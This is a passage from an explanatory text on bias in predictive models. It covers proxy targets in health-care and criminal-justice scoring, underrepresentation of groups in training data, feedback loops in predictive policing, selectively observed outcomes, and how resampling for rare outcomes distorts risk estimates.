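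The argument is convincing against treating every gap in error rates as a defect. But it applies only to models with good risk estimates, and calibration alone doesn't show that the estimates are good. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and scores people only by neighbourhood. If Black and White residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank turns away many creditworthy people who live in high-risk areas. A careless developer could produce the same result by leaving out income and credit history.

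A score may also be calibrated for one attribute and not for another. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but women with a score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes a similar problem at an online lender. The auditors trained a model on the same features as the lender's risk score, without race or gender, and tested that model instead of the lender's score. Its scores were miscalibrated, which they think explains at least part of why the lender's loans were more profitable for some groups than for others.

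If a gap comes from historical bias, developers can still change what happens to the people the model flags. Chouldechova points out that some American risk scores are meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score leads to something closer to help than to punishment. A false alarm then does much less harm. Suresh and Guttag suggest that developers might instead sample the training records so that the sample no longer reflects the old inequality. But the resulting scores would misstate present risk, and a bank relying on them would make some loans that borrowers can't repay.

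### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a harmful proxy outcome comes from American health care. Health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many systems use commercial software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Outside researchers rarely learn what a commercial model is trained to predict, but this study's data included the model's inputs, target and scores, as well as the patients' later health records.

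The patients came from a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. All were insured; 6,079 were Black and 43,539 were White. The software predicted each patient's total medical costs for the year using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

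Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score had nearly equal costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5% they were $35,541 and $34,059. The software was therefore well calibrated by race for cost, which was what it was designed to predict.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. These counts rely on diagnoses, so they could understate illness among people who see doctors less. As a second check, laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

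This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Poverty makes it harder to see a doctor even with insurance, for instance because of transport, work or childcare. Distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes may also reduce the care that Black patients get. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill these patients are.

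Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on the programme by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation overstates what changing the target alone could achieve, because it used the patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to a model in advance.

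To test that change, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a second experiment. They trained three new models on two thirds of the data, excluding race and varying only the target. They then looked at the patients in the remaining third whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
|---|---|---|---|
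| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The racial make-up of the selected group varied far more than performance did. The model trained to predict illness selected nearly twice as many Black patients as the one trained to predict cost. All three had the same kind of training data and method, so the choice of target must explain the difference.

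Doctors' judgement corrected little of this. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training procedure. With the new target, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

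Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment. Obermeyer and colleagues offered to help remove bias from other health algorithms for free, according to *Research Insights*, a summary by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The maker's national analysis suggests that the hospital was probably typical. Rival products probably share the weakness to some degree, since a Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost, but the size of the effect in those products is less certain.

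The case has since become a standard warning in guidance for medical models. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* places the choice of target in its first stage, before any training, and asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the cost target would have passed a conventional validity test, because cost is easy to measure and a good indicator of how much care people use.

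Ordinary error rates can hide the problem just as completely. Suppose 100 people in each group need extra care, and high costs identify 90 of them in group A but only 60 in group B. A model that reproduced the cost label perfectly would have a measured miss rate of zero in both groups, but it would still miss 10% of the people who need extra care in A and 40% in B.

### Arrest in place of offending

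COMPAS and similar tools try to predict whether someone will commit another crime, but the data usually record only arrests or convictions. Many crimes never lead to either. In 2015, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, according to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that Black and White people who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use.

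Suppose 40% of defendants in each group reoffend, and the police arrest half of the reoffenders in group A and three quarters in group B. The recorded base rates will be 20% in A and 30% in B. A model trained on these records will give people in B higher scores on average, and can still pass a calibration test, because the test uses the same arrests. It will probably also have a higher false alarm rate in B. The developers could then use Chouldechova's equation to attribute this gap to different base rates, even though the two groups reoffend at the same rate.

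The defence of COMPAS therefore depends on how far its base rates reflect offending rather than policing. If Black and White defendants reoffended at the same rate and nobody was arrested wrongly, a Black reoffender would have to be about 1.3 times as likely to be arrested as a White one to produce the recorded rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. For violent offences, with rates of 21% and 12%, the factor would have to be about 1.75. Researchers generally think that arrests for violence are less distorted than arrests for minor crimes, so some of the difference in violent arrests probably reflects offending. For this reason, some developers predict only violent arrests, although these are rarer and so harder to learn from.

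Arrest records can also create feedback loops. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025) describes one in software that directs police patrols. The software sends more officers to places with recent crimes, they discover more crimes there, and the new records justify sending still more officers. The paper reports that existing software produces such loops even when it starts from randomly generated crime histories. Suresh and Guttag describe the same mechanism in factories. If a company counts workers' errors but watches one site more closely, that site will appear to have worse workers, and the company may then watch it even more closely.

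### Past hiring decisions in place of ability

Employers often disagree about what makes a good employee, so a model's developers have to choose among several imperfect targets. One is whether past recruiters hired an applicant. These labels can accurately record whom the company hired, but they become a proxy when the company uses them to measure ability to do the job. If recruiters turned away capable women, the model learns to do the same.

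Supervisors' ratings are closer to job performance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect them too. The ratings also exist only for people the company hired. A more objective measure isn't necessarily fairer. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a company that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this target puts them at a disadvantage, even if the company records lateness accurately and they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

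### Checks before training

The first step is to write down the intended quantity without mentioning any column in the dataset. For the care programme, this might be "how much a patient's health would improve with extra help". Predicting illness may not capture this, since the sickest patients aren't always the ones a nurse can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume they are.

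Next, developers can trace how the quantity they intend to predict gets recorded, and check whether each step works differently for different groups. For an illness to appear as a cost, the patient has to notice it, reach a doctor, receive a diagnosis and get treatment, and somebody has to bill for it. One group may drop out more often at any of these steps.

It helps to put numbers on the list. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) represents label bias as a set of probabilities that can differ by group. Let p be the true base rate in group g, u the chance that a true positive gets a negative label, and o the chance that a true negative gets a positive one. Then

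recorded base rate in g = p(1 − u) + (1 − p)o

In the arrest example, p is 0.4 and o is 0 for both groups, while u is 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B, which gives the recorded rates of 20% and 30%. Developers can't determine u and o from the dataset alone, so they need outside evidence, such as a survey that asks people about crimes the police never recorded. If that evidence is weak, they can try a range of values for u and o and check whether the difference between the groups remains.

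If the recorded base rates seem trustworthy but unequal, the bank can use Chouldechova's equation to predict the gap in false alarm rates. Suppose it wants a PPV of 60% and a miss rate of 40% in both groups. With base rates of 28% and 40%, the false alarm rates would have to be 16% and 27%. The bank can decide whether to accept that gap before spending any money on a model.

Finally, developers can compare several targets, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, by training a small trial model on the same inputs for each target and looking at whom each model selects. They should also check each model's calibration by group against the other targets. The cost model was calibrated across groups for cost but not for illness. If the models select mostly the same people, the choice of target matters little. If one group's share of those selected ranges from 14% to 27% depending on the target, the developers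 need to justify their choice by the quantity they intend to measure, not by convenience.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a related test for finished models, which also works on trial models. The test assumes that nobody can observe the ideal target, and uses several reasonable proxies and an "impermissible" one that the model should not be predicting, such as race, gender or an outcome other than the intended one. A model might pass a test against a single reasonable proxy and still be very good at predicting the impermissible one. For the care programme, developers could use chronic conditions and emergency admissions as the reasonable proxies, and spending on elective treatment as the impermissible one.

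Agreement among the candidate targets is reassuring only if they don't share a flaw. Diagnoses, prescriptions and costs all depend on a patient having seen a doctor, so all three can understate illness in the same group. A blood test offered to a random sample of patients would be a better comparison.

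## Collecting the sample and who is left out of it

Once developers have chosen what to predict, they need records of people for whom they already know the answer. These people are rarely representative of everyone the model will serve. A group is underrepresented when its share of the training data is smaller than its share of the people the model will serve, as when group B makes up 20% of a clinic's patients but 8% of its training records.

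A model can make more errors on a group that has few records in the training data, for two reasons. The developers may have too few examples to estimate anything about the group reliably. The model may also have to apply a single rule to all groups, and the largest group mostly determines that rule. More records from the smaller group make the estimates more reliable, but they may do little to fix a shared rule that doesn't fit that group.

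### Too few examples

Suppose the clinic wants to estimate the risk of illness among patients with a certain symptom, and the true risk is 30% in both groups. With 400 such patients from A, the estimate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. With 25 from B, the standard error is about 9 points, so an estimate of 20% or 40% would not be surprising, and the model would give many B patients the wrong score. The error depends on the number of records from B, not their share. A group that makes up 1% of a million records has 10,000 records, which is often enough.

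Records from other groups can help too. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, work through a linear model in which every feature has the same effect in both groups, but one group starts from a higher level than the other. If σ² is the noise, n_g the number of records from group g, n the total number of records and d the number of features, then

expected squared error in group g ≈ σ²(1 + 1/n_g) + a term that grows with d/n

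Everybody's records help to estimate the shared effects, but only B's records help to estimate B's starting level.

### One cut-off for two groups

Now suppose that the clinic diagnoses the illness from a single test value between 0 and 100. People in A are ill if their value is above 50, and people in B if it is above 40. Values are spread evenly in both groups, 80% of the records come from A, and the model may use only one cut-off. For a cut-off c between 40 and 50, the share of all patients whom the model gets wrong is

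average error = 0.8 × (50 − c)/100 + 0.2 × (c − 40)/100

| Cut-off | Errors in A | Errors in B | Errors overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 0% | 8% |
| 45 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 2% |

Raising the cut-off by one point removes false alarms for 1% of A, which is 0.8% of all patients, and adds misses for 1% of B, which is 0.2% of all patients. Training that minimises the average error will therefore raise the cut-off to 50. The model then makes no mistakes in A but misses one in six ill patients in B.

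The number of patients doesn't appear in the formula, so another million records with the same mix of groups would leave the cut-off at 50. This can happen even if B isn't underrepresented, since the sample matches the clinic's patients exactly if 20% of them belong to B. Adding records from B until the groups were equal would make every cut-off from 40 to 50 equally good on average. The developers could then spread the errors more evenly between the groups, but to remove them, the model would need a feature that separates the groups, such as a second blood marker, and enough flexibility to apply a cut-off of 50 to one group and 40 to the other.

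The example is extreme, because the best cut-off would be 50 even if A had only 51% of the records. When illness depends less sharply on the test value, training usually produces a compromise closer to the majority's pattern. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on software that grades the answers of students still learning English, shows why. Training adjusts the model in small steps that reduce the average error, and each group's influence on a step is weighted by its share of the sample.

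Kumar and Cui (2026), in *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, used artificial genomes to predict a trait from 3,000 genetic variants. Each dataset had 100,000 people, some with European ancestry and the rest from one other group. They separately varied the other group's share, from 10% to 50%, and the correlation between the variants' effects in the two groups, from 0 to 1. A neural network trained on everybody was less accurate for the smaller group, but the gap was close to zero when the shares were equal or the variants had the same effects in both groups.

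When Kumar and Cui trained a separate network for each group, it no longer helped for variants to have the same effects across groups, because each network learned only from its own group's records. Only increasing the smaller group's share of the data narrowed the accuracy gap. A third method, training on Europeans first and then adjusting the network on the smaller group, narrowed the gap in every setting where it had been at least 0.01 on their accuracy measure. Differences in how common the variants were had little effect. This suggests that groups can differ a good deal in their features without much harm, as long as those features are related to the outcome in the same way in each group.

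### Gender Shades and the re-tests

The best-known evidence on underrepresentation comes from tests of commercial software that classifies a face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They built a new set of test photographs from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, because existing sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people. A dermatologist provided the final skin-type ratings on a standard six-point scale, which they divided into lighter and darker halves.

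| Share misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were of consistent quality and showed people of many skin types. The products still misclassified 24–36% of the darker-skinned women in these portraits, but at most 1.6% of the lighter-skinned men.

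These results don't show what caused the gap, because none of the companies disclosed its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the data may have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that are more common among darker-skinned people. A shortage of dark-skinned faces alone doesn't explain all the figures, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men.

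The companies' response is better evidence. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, did much worse, with error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, Microsoft had collected more diverse training data, but it had also improved the classifier. The new data probably accounted for part of the improvement, though nobody outside the company can say how much. The three companies also knew by then what kinds of portraits they would be tested on.

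Later tests of face detection, the simpler task of finding a face in a picture, gave mixed results. VentureBeat's *Bias persists in face detection systems from Amazon, Microsoft, and Google* reports that University of Maryland researchers found all three companies' services more likely to fail on older and darker-skinned people. In *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), researchers trained detectors on data that left out one ethnic group at a time. This made little difference to most groups, even the one left out. But detection of Black people's faces got worse when they were left out, and was worse than for other groups even when they were included.

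### Sex balance in chest X-rays

Researchers can isolate the effect of the sample by controlling the training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), using a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 diseases. They varied the share of training images that came from women (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) while keeping the total number fixed, and gave men and women the same number of images with each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and measured the AUC for each sex.

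Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Models trained on an equal mix did about as well for each sex as models trained on that sex alone, but when one sex made up only 25% of the images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with an equal mix. Larrazabal and colleagues confirmed the pattern with two other kinds of network and a second collection of X-rays.

Balanced data did not close every gap. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the analysis with one image per patient, because some patients had contributed as many as 184. In the first collection, models detected a collapsed lung better in men, even when trained only on images of women. In the second collection, the result for collapsed lungs was the opposite.

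One possible explanation was anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that the shadow of the breast can hide signs of disease from human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this explanation by cropping out the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They also trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. For a collapsed lung, large gaps appeared only when the test images came from the first collection, whichever one the models had trained on. This suggests a problem with those records, such as wrong labels or poorer images, that more women in the training data would not fix.

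There is similar evidence for age, though from less controlled comparisons. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* compares two models trained on photographs of the eye. In one training set, 28% of people were under 40 and 4% were over 70. In the other, 1.5% were under 40 and 52% were over 70. In detecting eye disease caused by diabetes, the model trained on the younger set had an AUC 0.073 higher than the other model's for young people and 0.047 lower for old people. The two sets came from different populations, so age may not explain the whole difference.

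### Dividing a sampling budget

If a clinic can afford only a certain number of new records, it has to decide how many should come from each group. Rolf and colleagues extend the learning curve that Chen and colleagues used, by adding a term for records from other groups:

error in g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g

Here σ_g sets how much the group's own records matter and τ_g how much the total matters, p and q determine how fast the two terms shrink, and δ_g is again the error left with unlimited data. If p and q are the same for all groups and γ_g is a group's share of the population, the average error over the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to

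(γ_g σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose A is 80% of the population and B 20%, with equal σ and p = 1. The shares are then proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, so two thirds of the sample comes from A and one third from B. Compared with a sample that mirrors the population, this lowers the part of the average error that depends on each group's own records by 10%. That part falls by 40% in B and rises by 20% in A. So taking extra people from the small group makes sense even for a developer who cares only about average accuracy, because the first records from a group reduce error more than later ones.

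Rolf and colleagues varied the proportions of different groups in a sample while keeping its total size fixed. They did this with five datasets, including skin photographs, book reviews and the Adult income data. Across most moderate mixes, the average error hardly changed while each group's own error changed considerably, so developers can often reduce one group's error with little effect on the average. Extreme mixes raised the average error. For skin photographs, it rose sharply once people aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the sample.

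Using the formula to plan a real collection is harder. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres. They fitted the curves and chose the mix for a new sample that should minimise the error in the worse-off genre. Over ten trials, the recommended mix did better on average than equal shares or the population's shares, and it didn't raise the average error. But it depended heavily on which reviews were in the pilot. For a new sample of 40,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

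### When a group gains nothing from its own data

Recent studies have found many cases in which more data from a group did not improve a model's results for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on a random part of a dataset and trained them further on 11 mixes of the same size, in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this further training included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its further training had included none of them.

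The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, comparing only people with the same label, was a better predictor of which groups would benefit than three common explanations, all of which failed. These were how rare the group had been in the original training, how badly the model did on it at first, and how unevenly its outcomes were divided. Alloula and colleagues illustrate this with a model that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The model represents red and green digits similarly apart from colour, so training on green digits is enough for it to sort red ones, but training on digits below five helps it little with those above.

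In two large radiology models, balancing the data used for further training by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by the type or angle of X-ray raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. These models had already trained on more than a million images, which probably limited the effect of changing the mix. Alloula and colleagues found the same pattern, with larger effects, when they trained models from scratch.

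Adding data from another source can also make a model less accurate for some groups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive care records from one American hospital and then added up to 1,000 from another, using 12 hospitals in all. At one hospital, data from any of the others improved accuracy for White and Black patients but lowered it for those recorded as "Other". Increasing the number or share of a group's records didn't reliably improve accuracy for that group, and choosing hospitals with similar patients didn't help either.

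Tan and colleagues tested on only 400 patients per hospital, so some of this volatility must be sampling error in the smaller groups. Their clearest finding was that accuracy was lower in groups for which the model predicted the outcome much more or less often than it occurred. This is partly arithmetic, because the error rate is always at least as large as the difference between those two frequencies. Still, the pattern gives developers a reason to compare outcome rates before they merge records from two hospitals. Wrong labels may matter more than people missing from the sample, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found.

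### Outcomes that only some people reveal

A sample can also leave people out because of an earlier decision about them. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. An employer sees the work only of people it hired, and a court can observe reoffending only among people it released. Lee, Padh and colleagues point out in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) that this most affects groups whom lenders excluded in the past, because banks already have fewer records of them.

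Suppose 1,000 people in group B apply for loans, and 400 of them would default. Loan officers interview them all and approve 300, of whom 30 default. If the officers relied on impressions that nobody recorded, the approved applicants look like the refused ones in the bank's files. A model trained on the approved applicants' records will estimate a default risk of 10% for people like these, when the true figure is 40%. The model will seem well calibrated in testing, because the test records also come from the 300 approved applicants. The error will appear only when the bank uses the model in place of the officers.

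Selection can also hurt the applicants. Suppose the officers had instead refused the other 700 because they had no credit history, and the new model also refuses such people. Of the 270 approved applicants who repaid, the model would refuse 27, so the bank measures a false alarm rate of 10%. But 330 of the refused applicants would also have repaid, and the model would refuse them too, so the true rate is 357 out of 600, or almost 60%. If the bank had approved nearly everyone in group A, the rate it measured for that group would be about right, and it could miss a large gap between the groups.

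A model may even appear to work better for the group with fewer records. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* describes a model that predicts long-term opioid use after surgery. Black patients were less than 5% of the sample, yet the model's AUC was substantially higher for them than for White patients. The difference shrank when the researchers compared Black and White patients with similar characteristics, and the same happened with a second model. They consider unequal access to care as one possible reason that the Black and White patients on record differ in their characteristics.

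The direct remedy is to observe some of the missing outcomes. A bank can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and give them extra weight in training and testing to represent the other applicants it refuses. Lee and colleagues suggest making such approvals more likely where the model is less certain, and in their simulations this improved fairness measures without reducing the lender's returns. They also list serious drawbacks. Two similar applicants can get different answers by chance, which may break discrimination law, and a court or an employer would find it hard to defend such a lottery. The benefits can also be slow. In an earlier experiment they cite, randomised strategies overtook fixed rules only after 50 rounds of decisions.

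### Decisions that choose the next data

If a model's decisions determine what data its developers collect next, an error can persist or grow. A bank that refuses everyone without a credit history never gets the repayment records that might lead it to change that policy. In the policing loop from the previous section, records instead accumulate in one place. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains this with a model of an urn of coloured balls.

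In the simplest model by Ensign and colleagues, one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn contains one ball for each past crime on record, coloured by area. Each morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour. In the model, the officer finds crimes in proportion to the true crime rate, so the police are not prejudiced.

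Even so, the records don't converge to the truth. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols in each is random and depends on the starting records. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, every patrol eventually goes to B. Suppose B has 60% of the balls. The chance of adding a ball is 0.6 × 0.11 = 0.066 for B and 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.040 for A, so 62% of new balls are for B. This is more than B's current share, and the same happens at any other share, so B's lead keeps growing.

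Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. Patrols assigned in proportion to drug crime would have spent 56.7% of their time in the area with more of it, but the urn model moved towards sending all patrols there. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the distortion but didn't remove it, even under the generous assumption that residents report crime equally well everywhere.

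The correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover. If 60% of patrols go to B, the department keeps only 40% of the discoveries from B and 60% of those from A. The chances of adding a ball become 0.6 × 0.11 × 0.4 = 0.0264 for B and 0.4 × 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.0240 for A, matching the true ratio of 11 to 10. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial patrol-planning product, this brought the predictions close to the correct ratio, although they remained noisy. The correction only removes the effect of where officers go. If officers are quicker to record an offence in one area than in the other, as may well happen, the corrected records will still be wrong.

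### Checks on the sample

Developers can begin by comparing each group's share of the training data with its share of the people the model will serve, which for a clinic means its future patients, not the general population. They should count people rather than rows, since a few patients may account for many X-rays. They should also make a separate comparison among people who actually have the illness, because a group can have many records but few cases. If earlier decisions determined whose outcomes are known, developers should also compare the groups' shares before and after those decisions.

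Next, the developers can check whether more records from B would still lower its miss rate by drawing B's learning curve while keeping all of A's training records. They should also train a model on B alone. In the cut-off example, this model would soon find a cut-off near 40 and beat the shared model on B, showing that the shared rule is at fault. If the curve is flat and the separate model does no better, the developers should look for better features or check the labels.

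The same curves can help decide whom to sample next. In the clinic example, the curves given earlier predict that another 1,000 records from B would lower B's miss rate from 40% to about 37%, while another 1,000 from A would lower A's by only 0.2 percentage points. Such forecasts are unstable, so collecting a modest batch, retraining the model and refitting the curves is safer than spending the whole budget at once. Rolf and colleagues add that collecting data from a particular group can subject its members to extra surveillance or bypass their consent, so the people whose records would help most should have a say in whether the clinic collects them.

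## Handling a rare outcome by resampling

When an illness is rare, even a sample that matches the clinic's patients contains few ill people. This is called class imbalance, which means that one outcome is much rarer than the other in the training data. Many developers respond by resampling, which means dropping, repeating or synthesising training records until both outcomes are equally common. Resampling usually reduces the number of ill people the model misses, but it also inflates the model's risk estimates and can widen some gaps between groups.

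### Why rare outcomes get missed

If all mistakes are equally bad, a model should predict "ill" only when illness is more likely than not. If 10% of patients are ill, the odds of illness start at 1 to 9, so a patient's features have to be more than nine times as common among ill patients as among healthy ones before the model should predict "ill". Many ill patients don't have such features, so the model classifies them as healthy.

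The rarer an illness is in a group, the stronger the evidence must be before the model predicts it. Suppose the clinic uses a blood marker to predict a second illness, which affects 20% of group A and 5% of group B, two groups of equal size. In both groups the marker averages 0 in healthy patients and 2 in ill ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The model estimates every risk correctly, and it has each patient's group as an input or can infer it from other features. To predict illness, it needs evidence of more than 4 to 1 in A and more than 19 to 1 in B, so it misses 38% of ill patients in A and 68% in B. If the model had no information about group, it would use one cut-off for everyone and the miss rates would be equal.

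Rare positives also leave the model less to learn from, since 2,000 training records from B would include only about 100 ill patients. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, use the term "underestimation" for a model that gives a group too few positive answers. They measure it with a score:

underestimation score = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) / P(Y = 1 | G = g)

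A score below 1 means the model predicts fewer positives in the group than there are. Blanzeisky and Cunningham generated 5,000 fictional college applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with lower test scores, and trained seven kinds of classifier. They varied how rare admission was overall and how rare admitted applicants from the disadvantaged group were. Underestimation was worst when both were rarest, even though they had tuned every model for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that a model gets right. They think the models were too simple to pick up weak patterns in so few positives. They also found that noisy features and strong regularisation (limits on a model's complexity) made the problem worse.

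False alarms can offset misses in the underestimation score, so it is not an error rate. The clinic's first model flags 15% of patients in B when 10% are ill, so its score there is 1.5, yet it misses 40% of the ill patients.

### Five remedies

Developers have five common ways to make a model pay more attention to a rare outcome:

- Undersampling drops records with the common outcome at random. With a 10% illness rate, the clinic would keep one healthy patient in nine.
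- Random oversampling repeats records with the rare outcome.
- SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates artificial records with the rare outcome.
- Class weights make each mistake on a rare case count for more in training. A weight of nine has much the same effect as including each ill patient nine times.
- A lower threshold turns more scores into a yes and leaves the training alone.

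Chawla and colleagues introduced SMOTE in 2002. It takes an ill patient with features x_i, picks one of the five most similar ill patients, x_j, and places a new patient at a random point on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If the two patients are aged 50 and 60, with blood pressures of 140 and 160, and λ is 0.3, the artificial patient is 53 and has a blood pressure of 146. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the paper that introduced the method, half of them from outside computer science.

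### How balancing inflates risk

A model trained on balanced data learns that half of all patients are ill. If p is a patient's true risk and β the share of healthy patients that the developers kept, the model's score becomes

score = p / (p + β(1 − p))

For the clinic, β is 1/9. A patient with a true risk of 5% gets a score of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/9), or 32%. A true risk of 10% becomes 50%, and a true risk of 20% becomes 69%. A doctor who reads these scores as probabilities will greatly overestimate the danger to most patients.

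The formula also explains why balancing reduces misses. Since a true risk of 10% now gets a score of 50%, a threshold of 50% on the new scores is the same as a threshold of 10% on the old ones. The clinic could have lowered the threshold to 10% instead and kept its risk estimates intact. *Correcting Class Imbalance in Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Tabular Classification* (2026) confirms this for TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. TabPFN is trained in advance on a huge number of artificial tables and predicts the labels in a new table directly from the example rows it receives. A threshold equal to the rare outcome's share gave approximately the best balanced accuracy at shares of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), which describes a later version of the model, reports that tuning the threshold also substantially improved F1, a measure that accounts for both misses and wrongly flagged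 cases, on several imbalanced datasets.

Experiments with real patient data support the prediction about risk. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the classes by undersampling, random oversampling or SMOTE, and left the test data unchanged. None of the three methods consistently improved the AUC, which fell by between 0.002 and 0.01 on average. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where lower is better, rose by between 0.029 and 0.080. This is a large increase, since a model that gives everyone a risk of 10% when 10% of patients are ill has a Brier score of only 0.09.

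*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found less damage from SMOTE than Andersen and colleagues did. Across five public datasets, the average distance between predicted risks and observed frequencies was 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Liu tested only models that combine many decision trees, while Andersen and colleagues also included linear models, which may explain part of the difference.

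Undersampling did the most harm on a dataset with 1.4% positives, where the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu blames this mainly on the small number of training records left, about 50, because another model trained on equally few records had almost the same error. But those records were also balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the small sample from the effect of the changed illness rate.

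Developers can repair much of the damage by recalibrating. They set aside records with the original proportions and fit a curve that converts the model's scores into the frequencies observed in those records. In Liu's tests, this reduced the error after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021, which was lower than the error without resampling. Reversing the formula above can also help after undersampling, but Liu found that it doesn't work for SMOTE, whose artificial patients change what a typical ill patient looks like as well as the number of ill patients.

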